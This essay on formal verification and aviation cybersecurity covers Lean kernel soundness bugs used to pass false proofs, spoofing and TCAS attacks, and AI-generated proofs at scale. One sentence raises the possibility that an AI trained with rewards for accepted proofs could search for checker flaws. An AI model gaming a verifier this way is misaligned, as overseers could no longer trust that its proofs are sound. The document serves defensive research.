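On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written by a different developer in a different programming language, accepted it.

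De Moura (2026), who created Lean and leads its development, explains how this was possible in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's kernel did not check an argument that later dropped out of a definition, so the argument could be nonsense. Nanoda did check it, but had an unrelated flaw in how it handled one kind of expression, and the false proof used that kind of expression. The developers fixed Lean within an hour of receiving a report. They had fixed nanoda a week earlier, but Kumar's proof had passed the older version.

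More flaws followed in August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list five definite soundness bugs, which could let a false proof through. Two could get past Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs unless the user also ran an outside checker. The notes for the next release describe others, including a counter overflow in the runtime that could corrupt the kernel's memory.

| Flaw in Lean | Where it was | Did nanoda accept the false proof too? |
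|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (July) | Kernel | Yes, in an older version |
| Wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition (August) | Kernel | Yes |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons (August) | Kernel | No |
| Counter overflow (August) | Runtime | No |

The value of a second checker is disputed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Paulson originally developed Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4's proofs. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI system to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but the table shows that it is no guarantee.

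Checking a proof with two checkers is like using redundant channels in a flight computer. A proof written in good faith would almost never trigger unrelated flaws in both checkers, but someone who searches for flaws can build a proof that does.

Paulson argues for smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and the July bug was in those rules. Systems such as HOL Light derive the same definitions from a few simple principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof. This is a good argument, though Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle, which also works this way, has had soundness bugs.

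*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a new kernel, or proof checker, for Lean. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The AI model Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Lean's developers also produced a Rust version and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which makes the argument somewhat circular, but a false proof would now have to get past several different programs.

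Lean can also accept a false result when its kernel is working correctly, because it lets a proof rely on the output of a compiled function. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The company's researchers used this difference to produce a very short, meaningless "proof" of the theorem.

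### Could a checker flaw hide a real bug?

Flaws in a proof checker pose very little danger to engineers who are honestly trying to prove their own program correct. The program would have to violate its specification, and the invalid proof would have to happen to trigger a flaw that made the checker accept it. The bug behind the false Collatz proof could be reached only by sending a malformed definition straight to Lean's kernel, because the part of Lean that handles ordinary input rejects such definitions.

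Experience before 2026 supports this. When Schmalz (2012) asked Isabelle users whether stronger guarantees of soundness made a practical difference, Paulson replied from experience that prover bugs had never spoilt a piece of work, but that unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties often had. A developer of proof tools writes in *Fetzer*, a system-safety mailing list discussion, that the vast majority of prover bugs make the tool reject something valid.

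A flaw in the proof tool is more dangerous when the proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat. A dishonest supplier could search for such a flaw, and so could an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted. Rushby's allowance of about one in 100,000 for a flaw in the tool seems reasonable for accidents, but it does not apply to a supplier who is searching for one.

Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a company that had used Lean to produce evidence under DO-333 would have to recheck its proofs with a corrected kernel. The Airbus proofs use other tools, including Frama-C and Alt-Ergo, so the Lean flaws do not affect them. But those two tools have no small kernel that rechecks their results, so more of their code has to be correct. Far fewer people have used AI models to attack them than to attack Lean, so a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence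 that they contain few.

### Reading the pattern

Nearly all of these failures were at the edge of a proof, in unproved code, the specification, the hardware or the checker. Part of the reason is where people looked. Suppose that half the code in Fonseca's three systems was proved, that both halves were equally likely to contain bugs and that the team searched them equally well. The chance that all 11 coding bugs would be in the unproved half is

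(1/2)¹¹ = 1/2048

This would be strong evidence for proof if researchers had searched the proved and unproved parts equally hard. That is doubtful, since researchers who study verified software naturally concentrate on places where a proof might not apply. Csmith gives better evidence because it tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and did not target the unproved parts.

The cases are also few, and they come from projects that published their code. People write about flaws in verified software because they are surprising, while a test that finds nothing may never be published. An error in code with a finished proof would attract even more attention than one in an unproved driver, so researchers have good reason to look for such errors and report them.

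Android's pKVM is an unproved hypervisor, a program that keeps virtual machines apart, much as seL4 does. Researchers had already written a specification to test it against. Katsura, Memarian and Sewell (2026), in *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, had an AI agent extend that specification and look for violations. With less than a month of human work, they found four substantial bugs, some of which could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. seL4's proofs rule out such isolation failures for the versions they cover, assuming correct hardware. The pKVM results show that these bugs can survive in production software that security engineers have examined carefully, though one hypervisor is not enough to estimate how often.

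The parts of a system where a proof relies on assumptions or meets unproved code are also much smaller than the whole program, so testers can concentrate on them. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these parts, and the tests could detect 13 of their 16 bugs. In an avionics computer, these parts would include the code that decodes incoming messages, the assembly routines that Airbus tests instead of proving, and the drivers that read the hardware.

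## How do aviation's security rules deal with attackers, and where does proof fit?

Aviation authorities require aircraft makers to address attacks separately from errors and breakdowns. DO-178C, the software standard, and the guidance on safety assessments were both written with accidental faults in mind. The training company AFuzion quotes a definition from that safety guidance with the note that it is "not intended to cover sabotage". According to AFuzion, changing the official documents could have taken about a decade, so the standards committees wrote separate security documents and coordinated them with DO-178.

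DO-326A, known in Europe as ED-202A, sets out the process by which a company shows that an attack cannot make its aircraft unsafe. DO-356A/ED-203A supplies methods for that process, though other methods can be equally valid, according to standards supplier GlobalSpec's description of DO-326A. Both documents apply until the authority certifies the design. After that, DO-355A/ED-204A, RTCA's *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness* (2020), covers aircraft in service. In Europe, ED-202B replaced ED-202A in October 2024.

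These documents deal with "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". DO-356A's scope statement, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes malware and forged data in this term but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance. The definition therefore seems to cover a false navigation signal but not jamming, which drowns the real signal in noise.

### Assessing an attack on the rate limiter

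Suppose that driving a control surface past its limit would be catastrophic. A safety assessor calls this a failure condition and looks for its causes. If a faulty unit sends an out-of-range command once in 100,000 flight hours, and an independent monitor misses one such command in 100,000, the rate is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

which is within the guide rate of 10⁻⁹.

A security assessor starts from the same movement of the surface and gives it the same severity, but calls it a threat condition and asks how an attacker could cause it. One attack path might run from a maintenance laptop, through the computer that sends `cmd`, to the limiter. This path has no failure rate, so the assessor grades how difficult the attack would be.

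The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products, has a points system for rating how difficult an attack is. An attack that needs a month of work (4 points), an expert (6), sensitive design information (7), moderately restricted access (4) and specialised equipment (4) would score 25, which puts it in the most difficult class. If the design information then leaked onto the internet, the attack would lose 7 points and fall to 18, two classes lower, even though the aircraft had not changed.

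| | Safety assessment | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The surface passes its limit | Someone makes the surface pass its limit |
| Cause | A faulty unit and a missed alarm | A path from the maintenance laptop |
| Measure | 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour | 25 points of difficulty |
| Typical remedy | Independent units | Barriers that need separate attacks |
| What can overturn the result | A change in the equipment or its use | A leak, a better tool or a new connection |

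The company then adds protection until every attack path is hard enough to exploit, given the severity of its outcome. It might require a digital signature on anything the laptop loads and add the guard on `cmd`. The guard blocks the path that relies on overflow, but not one that sends a false command within the range. A second barrier adds little protection if both depend on the same laptop being secure.

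The points are judgements, and two competent assessors could easily differ by more than the 7 points that the leak removed. The list of paths is a bigger worry, because an attack that nobody thought of gets no score.

### The law in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the security requirements for airliners are still special conditions, which are rules the FAA issues for a single aircraft design when that design has a feature the general regulations did not foresee. The FAA first used them for security on the Boeing 787. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), which proposes replacing these special conditions with a general rule, counts 68 on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022.

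On 1 June 2026 the FAA issued another set of special conditions, for Honeywell's plan to connect the Boeing 757-200's previously isolated electronics to outside networks. Honeywell must protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, including access through maintenance. It must also identify and assess threats, protect against them, and give the airline procedures for maintaining that protection. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) calls the connection "novel or unusual", but the FAA did not seek public comment first because several earlier notices with the same substance had drawn no substantive comments.

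In 2016, a working group of officials and industry experts unanimously recommended a general rule, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider one. The FAA published its proposal in August 2024. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted on 1 June that the agency had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. The rule was still a proposal in mid-July, according to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

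The delay probably matters little for the security of new airliners, because the proposal would keep the same substantive requirements and ways of meeting them. The proposal also wouldn't save the FAA much money. The agency puts its own cost at $13,498 per special condition, so 68 of them in ten years come to about $92,000 a year. The stronger arguments for the rule are that every manufacturer would know the requirements in advance and that the requirements would match Europe's.

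GAO reports that, under the conditions, the company submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and tests on a prototype check that the protections work. If the airline has to do something to keep the aircraft secure, it also needs a network security programme, which the FAA monitors. GAO found that this process and the proposed rule together followed the main practices it had identified for managing such risks, but it reviewed only procedures and did not try to break into an aircraft.

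EASA, the European regulator, finalised its own requirement in July 2020, using the working group's wording. The requirement also covers small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing general rules sufficient. A civil version of DARPA's helicopter would therefore have to meet an explicit security requirement in Europe but not under the American proposal.

Europe also regulates the organisations around the aircraft, through rules called Part-IS. EASA's *Development of acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* names the two regulations behind them, (EU) 2022/1645 and 2023/203, which began to apply in October 2025 and February 2026. Manufacturers, airlines, maintenance companies and others must run an information security management system, which includes assessing their risks and reporting serious incidents. This matters indirectly for proof, because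 a manufacturer's proofs assume that the airline loads the software the engineers verified. Part-IS makes organisations responsible for protecting the computers and procedures that this assumption depends on.

### Where a proof can earn credit

The security documents have no counterpart to DO-333, which sets out when a proof may replace a test, but they do not exclude proof. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) recognises DO-326A as an acceptable means of compliance, but following this guidance is not mandatory, and a company may propose an alternative. The FAA planned a similar circular. A company that wanted security credit for a proof would therefore have to negotiate it, much as Airbus did for unit proof before DO-333 existed.

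Proof probably fits most easily in the software that provides the protection. Suppose a filter between the maintenance network and the flight computers must forward only correctly signed messages. This is an ordinary software requirement, so DO-178C and DO-333 already allow the company to prove it. The security assessor can then rule out every attack path that depends on the filter forwarding an unsigned message. The proof does not cover other paths, such as stealing the signing key or bypassing the filter.

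A proof could also contribute to what DO-356A calls refutation, in which evaluators try to show that a protection can fail, for example by sending it huge numbers of malformed messages. An analysis showing that the program never writes outside an array covers every message, including those the evaluators would not have tried. Such an analysis should not replace attack testing, since a human tester, not a proof, found the replay attack on DARPA's quadcopter.

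No proof can show that the list of attack paths is complete. Engineers can prove that a model of the architecture contains no path from the cabin to the flight computers, as DARPA's team did for commands to the quadcopter's motors. But the model contains only the connections the engineers put into it, so the proof would not cover a maintenance port they forgot.

### The dispute over the Boeing 787

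In 2018 Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive found a Boeing server that was open to the internet and held code for the 787. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2019, Santamarta described several flaws in a component that handles information for the crew and maintenance staff. The component sits between the networks open to the outside world and the network that carries flight-critical data. Santamarta argued that an attacker might use the flaws as a step towards the more critical systems, but had no aircraft on which to test this and did not claim to have shown a complete attack.

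Boeing rejected the conclusion. It said that IOActive had examined one part of the network with rudimentary tools and without access to the larger system, and that other protections prevented the attack. Boeing's engineers had tried and failed to exploit the flaws in a laboratory and on a 787. Honeywell, which supplied the component, also reported no threat to flight safety, and the FAA was satisfied with Boeing's assessment.

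The two sides were partly answering different questions. The component could contain real programming errors even if the barriers around it held. DARPA's helicopter, for example, kept flying while attackers had full control of its camera software. Boeing's account of the immediate danger seems more plausible, because Boeing could test the whole system and nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete attack path. But a failed attempt by Boeing's own engineers is modest evidence, and outsiders could not examine the tests.

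A proof of isolation would have narrowed the disagreement. Boeing could have published the theorem and its assumptions while keeping the code private, and let an independent laboratory check that the proof matched the aircraft. Critics could then have challenged specific assumptions, such as the settings of the network switches. Because secret design information can leak, as it did here, an assessor should be reluctant to award many points for it.

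GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (October 2020) said there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on the computer systems of commercial aeroplanes. In July 2026, GAO said the same of avionics. This is reassuring about the past, but aeroplanes now have many more outside connections.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. For each satellite i, it solves

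dᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where dᵢ is the apparent distance, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Suppose engineers prove that the program always solves these equations correctly. An attacker then transmits false signals that are consistent with one another and correspond to a place 50 kilometres away. The program returns that place and still meets its specification, which relates the answer only to the signals. Engineers could instead require the answer to be the aircraft's true position, but they could prove this only by assuming that the signals are genuine.

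Such false signals, known as spoofing, have become routine near several conflict zones. Six countries around the Baltic reported to the UN's civil aviation agency that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights from January to April 2025. In April it affected more than a quarter of the flights in the region. These figures include jamming as well as spoofing, and most of the flights continued safely using other means of navigation. But a false position can also reach the terrain warning system, and crews have received alerts to pull up while cruising far above any mountain.

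GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a second report from the congressional auditors, mapped hotspots of jamming and spoofing. It found that the FAA had identified these threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the ways to reduce them, and had no defined way to detect all of them in real time. It also warned that some text messages between the ground and aircraft lack adequate authentication, so someone could forge a message cancelling a clearance. The Department of Transportation agreed to all nine recommendations.

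Engineers can check satellite positions against an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement with its own sensors. This can expose a position that jumps 50 kilometres in a second, but it is less useful against an error that grows slowly, because inertial positions also drift. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation messages since July 2025, but most airliners' receivers were not designed to check the signatures. Signatures also do not stop an attacker from replaying a genuine signal.

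### Aircraft that are not there

The collision-avoidance system TCAS II questions the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and estimates from the replies how soon another aircraft could come dangerously close. If an aircraft is 5,000 metres away and closing at 200 metres a second, that time is

5,000 / 200 = 25 seconds

At some altitudes, this is when TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. The system's logic has had unusually careful treatment, including a formal specification of its requirements that Nancy Leveson's research group wrote for the FAA in the early 1990s.

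On 21 January 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on two weaknesses that researchers in Italy and Switzerland had found in TCAS II. Forged signals can make a non-existent aircraft appear and may trigger an instruction to avoid it. With older transponders, an attacker can also imitate a ground station and lower the system's sensitivity until it stops giving such instructions. GAO lists this kind of impersonation among the possible results of attacks on aviation systems.

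In its advisory, CISA said both attacks had worked in a laboratory but needed very specific conditions and were unlikely outside one. It offered no remedy for the first weakness, but newer equipment removes the second.

A perfect proof of the TCAS software would not have prevented either attack. Correct software would still issue an instruction to avoid an aircraft when a reply indicates one 25 seconds away, and it would still reduce its sensitivity when it receives a valid request from the ground. The assumption that only real aircraft and ground stations transmit is part of the radio protocol, which dates from a time when suitable transmitters were expensive and rare.

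That assumption can fail without an attacker. In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that did not exist. Senator Ted Cruz said the source was counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service and the Navy were testing on a similar frequency.

The certification rules are poorly suited to this kind of weakness. They require each manufacturer to protect its own design, but no manufacturer can add authentication to TCAS on its own, because every other aircraft has to understand the messages. The change has to come through the international standards, and old and new equipment would have to operate together for years.

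### Patching a certified aircraft

Web browser developers may release a fix within days of someone finding a flaw. An avionics company has to analyse what the fix affects, repeat the relevant verification, satisfy the authority and then load the new software onto every aircraft. These steps prevent new errors but leave a known weakness open for longer. GAO lists poor patching among the weaknesses that aviation incident reports have highlighted.

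In the A320 recall of 2025, airlines returned most of the affected aircraft to an earlier software version within days, because the authorities had already approved it. Going back will often be impossible for a security flaw, since the earlier version may have the same flaw or an older one that the update had fixed.

Security rules can add work for companies that modify aircraft. When EASA proposed its requirement in 2019, the Swiss regulator objected that these companies would need an extra risk assessment and might struggle to get the data for it from the original manufacturer, according to the comments EASA published. The revised process document, EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), improves the guidance on analysing the impact of a change and adds a questionnaire for it. Companies still had questions about applying the documents, and EUROCAE published answers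 in July 2026 in *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026).

Proofs that cover one function at a time could make part of this faster. Let P and Q be the old precondition and postcondition of a function, and P′ and Q′ the new ones. The proofs of all the functions that call it remain valid if

P ⟹ P′ and (P and Q′) ⟹ Q

The corrected function must accept everything the old one accepted, and for those inputs it must guarantee at least as much. Adding the guard to the rate limiter meets both conditions. The new precondition allows any value of `cmd`, including the old range, and the postcondition is the same. In a program of 1,000 functions, the engineers would have to prove only the corrected function again and could keep the other 999 proofs. Many security corrections have this form because they add a check on an input.

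The engineers must still recalculate the worst-case execution time, because the guard takes time to run. They must also recompile the program, repeat the analysis of run-time errors and rerun at least some tests on the real computer. The authority has to accept the argument that nothing else changed. Proof would shorten the technical part of the delay, but may do little to shorten the administrative part or the time it takes to install the change on every aircraft.

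Isolation can save more work. For example, replacing the camera software on DARPA's helicopter would not affect seL4's isolation proof. If the authority accepted the isolation argument once, an airline could in principle patch such software almost as fast as an office computer, as long as the patch did not change the permitted channels. The flight-critical software would still change slowly, but attackers would have fewer ways to reach it.

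The channel that delivers patches needs its own protection. The FAA lists loadable software and maintenance laptops among the sources of vulnerability, and an attacker who can load a fake update does not need to find a flaw in the existing program.

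## Does AI make proof affordable faster than it makes attack easier?

Most software is not formally verified because proof costs too much. The original proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 220 working days a year, that is about two lines of C per person per day.

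AI models suit this work because a wrong proof does little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model may invent nonsense, but a small proof checker will reject it and force the model to try again. Nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. Kleppmann also calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. That was too confident, since people using AI found several ways to do it in Lean in 2026. However, such flaws hardly matter unless someone exploits them on purpose.

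The models have improved quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of the coding agent Claude Code that completed many complex proof steps on its own but needed an expert to direct it. In June 2026 Lean reported a project that verified 39,000 lines in 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work four to five times faster.

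### Proofs that programs do not crash

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and the verification firm Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a response to AI models that can now easily find and exploit bugs.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the specifications came from fuzz tests that already existed. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a fuzzer's arbitrary bytes to a library. Software converted each test into a theorem of the form

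for every input x shorter than 64 MB, test(x) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Each of the 239 theorems covers every possible input, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000.

The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them.

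This is a large advance in scale, but the property proved is modest. Astrée proved something close to it for flight control programs nearly 20 years earlier, without AI. Those programs were all of one restricted kind, though, while the 123 libraries are ordinary software written without proof in mind. The new proofs also apply to the machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

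The theorems cover only single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET, they leave out multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when the program starts) and hardware faults. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard C library, so the theorems do not apply to the copies they run. The bug fixes still help those users, because most of the bugs are presumably in source code that all the versions share.

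The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have started on the x86 version of the problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates the extra difficulty with a function that compares two pieces of text. The function takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps in the RISC-V library, but 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the version that glibc, the usual Linux library, used on Zellic's processor. After about six weeks, the team published a proof, checked by Lean, that covers every run of a small program from launch to exit.

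That theorem still holds if the program crashes during start-up, before its own code begins. It also assumes a particular processor model and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Leip calls the release a research preview, and it is too early to tell what a proof of a larger x86 program would cost.

### Proofs about Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's proofs, published on 10 November 2026, cover fewer programs but establish much stronger properties. They are about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a key today cannot read earlier messages. Another is that the encryption becomes secure again after an attacker has temporarily broken into a device.

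*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two kinds of AI agent. One kind writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and the other searches for proofs on its own. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, people reviewed every specification, and the whole project took four weeks.

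The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a model of the ARM processor's instructions. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted lines in 260 hours, or about six and a half full-time weeks, while reading the proof would take more than 30 years. This greatly reduces how much people need to review, although the trusted lines can still contain a mistake or an unstated assumption.

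DeepMind's team also put two long-corrected flaws back into the code, and both times the agents proved that the result was insecure. If the specification had been too weak, the flawed versions would probably have passed. But the test was small, and both flaws were already known.

DeepMind's proofs found no new flaws. Earlier proofs about messaging usually covered the design but not the program, a gap that the attack on WPA2 exploited. DeepMind's proofs do cover a program, but only a small test program for one-to-one messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes. They leave out Signal's phone apps, group chats, key generation and timing leaks, and they assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are sound.

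The price is also unclear. Four weeks is very short for such a proof, but DeepMind's team built on earlier proofs about Signal and used a method that Google described as computationally demanding. Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software. Microsoft engineers working on the cryptographic library SymCrypt are more optimistic. Lean quotes one of them, Son Ho: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

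### Attackers can use the same models

AI has also made flaws easier to find. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, though Mozilla may also have put more people on the task. Axiom describes a flaw in Orchard, a system for private cryptocurrency payments, that went undetected through four years of testing and audits until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models.

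Defenders achieved these successes, but attackers could use the same method. Galois also mentions attackers who used Claude and GPT models while trying to break into the water system of the Monterrey area in Mexico. Galois has an interest in alarming readers because it sells formal methods, and an attempted intrusion is weak evidence of what attackers can achieve. The Firefox and Orchard cases are better evidence, since finding a flaw is the first step of many attacks.

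AI can also look for logic bugs, which a no-crash proof doesn't cover. A logic bug makes a program violate its intended rules, as when a rate limiter moves a control surface the wrong way. Fuzzers seldom detect these bugs because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI models to find them and concluded that the simplest worked best, so an attacker would not need elaborate tools to try it.

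Correcting flaws takes longer than finding them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to search other people's software for flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 claimed findings by early September, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number fixed had risen only to 217 by November. The ledger probably understates the repairs, because Anthropic updates it irregularly. Even so, the backlog is large, and somebody else might use a model to find any flaw that hasn't been fixed.

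Proof could break this cycle, but a partial proof helps less than the share of code it covers would suggest. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines has 20 exploitable flaws scattered at random, an average of one per 5,000 lines. Engineers then prove 95,000 lines and remove every flaw in them. An attacker who knows which lines they proved will search only the other 5,000, where flaws are as common as before, so finding the first one takes no longer.

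What has changed is how many flaws are left. The chance that all 20 were in the proved part is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so there is about one chance in three that the attacker will find nothing at all. If one flaw is left, the defenders may be able to find it first, because they too have only 5,000 lines to search. Cheap search therefore makes unproved edges more dangerous if their owners neglect them, and easier to clean up if they don't. Both flaws in the lean-zip case were in just such places.

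AI also removes some of the protection an aircraft gets from being difficult to attack. The attack on the rate limiter through a maintenance laptop scored 25 points for difficulty, including 4 for a month of work and 6 for an expert. If an AI model lets a merely proficient person do it in a week, the Common Criteria scheme gives only 1 point for time and 3 for expertise. The total falls to 19, two classes lower. The remaining 15 points are for secret design information, access to the aircraft's equipment and specialised tools, which a language model cannot supply. The need for these makes aircraft harder to attack than web browsers, and gives manufacturers a strong reason to guard their code and maintenance laptops.

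For ordinary software, attackers probably have the advantage now. They can use a better model the day it comes out, against programs that nobody has proved correct. A proof protects users only after someone has specified the program, proved it, fixed the bugs and distributed the new version. In aviation, the manufacturer must also get the change certified.

### Could an AI-written proof count as certification evidence?

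DO-178C sets objectives for the evidence about a program and does not require a human author. A company that relies on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool.

| Tool | Danger | Would it need qualification? |
|---|---|---|
| AI model that writes code | Puts an error into the program | No, if the company does all the usual checks on the code |
| AI model that writes proofs | Writes an invalid proof | No, if a qualified checker rechecks every proof |
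| Proof checker | Accepts an invalid proof | Yes |
| Program that translates code into formulas | Describes the code wrongly | Yes, unless someone checks each translation |
| AI model that replaces a human reviewer | Misses an error | Yes |

So proof is one of the easier uses of AI to certify, since the company can leave the AI model out of the argument. The use in the last row would be much harder to certify. Qualification relies on test cases, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, and passing a hundred cases is weak evidence that it will pass the next. Independence is another difficulty, because a model that writes the code, the contract and the review can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three.

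Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a process called FORGE with standards such as DO-178C in mind. An AI model writes a Java program from a list of requirements. Other software extracts formal models from the program and passes them to three verification tools, which look for different kinds of error. When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the AI model, which rewrites the program.

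The tests covered a ground robot, a robot that looks for gas leaks, and a safety controller that takes over from an underwater vehicle's operator to avoid collisions. All 15 runs ended with a program that passed every check, while none of 30 programs written in a single attempt did. When the AI model received only the compiler's error messages, every run still failed verification, so the feedback from the proofs made the difference.

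The controllers had between about 220 and 618 lines and were not aircraft software. A more basic problem for certification is that developers never have to read the formal models, which Wei and colleagues present as an advantage. DO-333 requires a company to show that a formal version of a requirement faithfully represents the original, so somebody would have to read the models or qualify the software that produces them. Wei and colleagues call the result a step toward certification.

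SPARK may offer a shorter route, because aircraft makers already use it and people can read its contracts in the code. Vaughan (2026) describes a process for security software based on the principle that nobody should trust an AI agent further than the process's checks can establish. The SPARK prover runs every time the agent changes the program, followed by tests against known results and checks that the program works with other software. A person reviews the specification at the end.

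Flight software has some features, such as fixed memory and simple loops, that make it easier to prove than the 123 libraries. Its size may not be a barrier either. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a flight program of a million instructions would need 33 million lines, less than a fifth of what Claude wrote for the libraries. But one large program may well be harder to prove than hundreds of small ones.

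Other features of flight software make proof harder. The theorems about the libraries establish that a program exits normally, but a flight control program should never exit. Engineers would instead have to prove that each cycle finishes and leaves the program ready for the next one. Each cycle must also finish on time. Anthropic, DeepMind and Zellic proved properties of what a program does, not how long it takes, so engineers would still need aiT and its detailed model of the processor.

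A flight computer also has to respond to interrupts and to devices that write into its memory, so Zellic's assumption that nothing interferes with the program would be false there. Researchers are already adding interrupts, devices and several cores to such models, so this limit may not last. The models would need a further extension to cover bits flipped by radiation or an attacker.

AI would save Airbus less than it would save a newcomer, because Airbus engineers already have very few proofs to finish by hand. Airbus could gain more by using AI to prove the assembly routines and the few C functions that it still tests. Claude's proofs apply directly to machine instructions, so assembly code is no special obstacle. A company like ESG, which doubted that it could afford deductive proof at all, could gain the most.

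Using AI to write proofs could also shorten the time a known flaw stays open. If a security fix changes a function's contract, the proofs of the functions that call it may no longer hold. An AI agent could repair those proofs overnight, though this would not speed up the authority's approval.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but customers of the new tools report the same thing. Dalal used Claude to formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptography (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*). Most of the human work went into getting the statements and definitions right, over dozens of rounds of review.

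The 239 theorems about crashes are a clear counterexample. No one had to write a specification for each library, because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* also describes verification tasks where nobody had to define "correct" for each case. Theorem Labs thinks AI's ability to write verified software is catching up with its ability to write ordinary software. It will probably catch up first on tasks like these.

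Ordinary testing can help check a specification when there is an existing program to compare with. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of the language. To check the specification, the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

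A new aircraft has no such reference for its most important properties. For example, an engineer who understands the aircraft has to supply the rule that no single faulty sensor may push the nose down. Flight software also already has good tools for the generic properties. Tolmach and Klaus are therefore largely right about avionics, though their claim is too broad for software in general.

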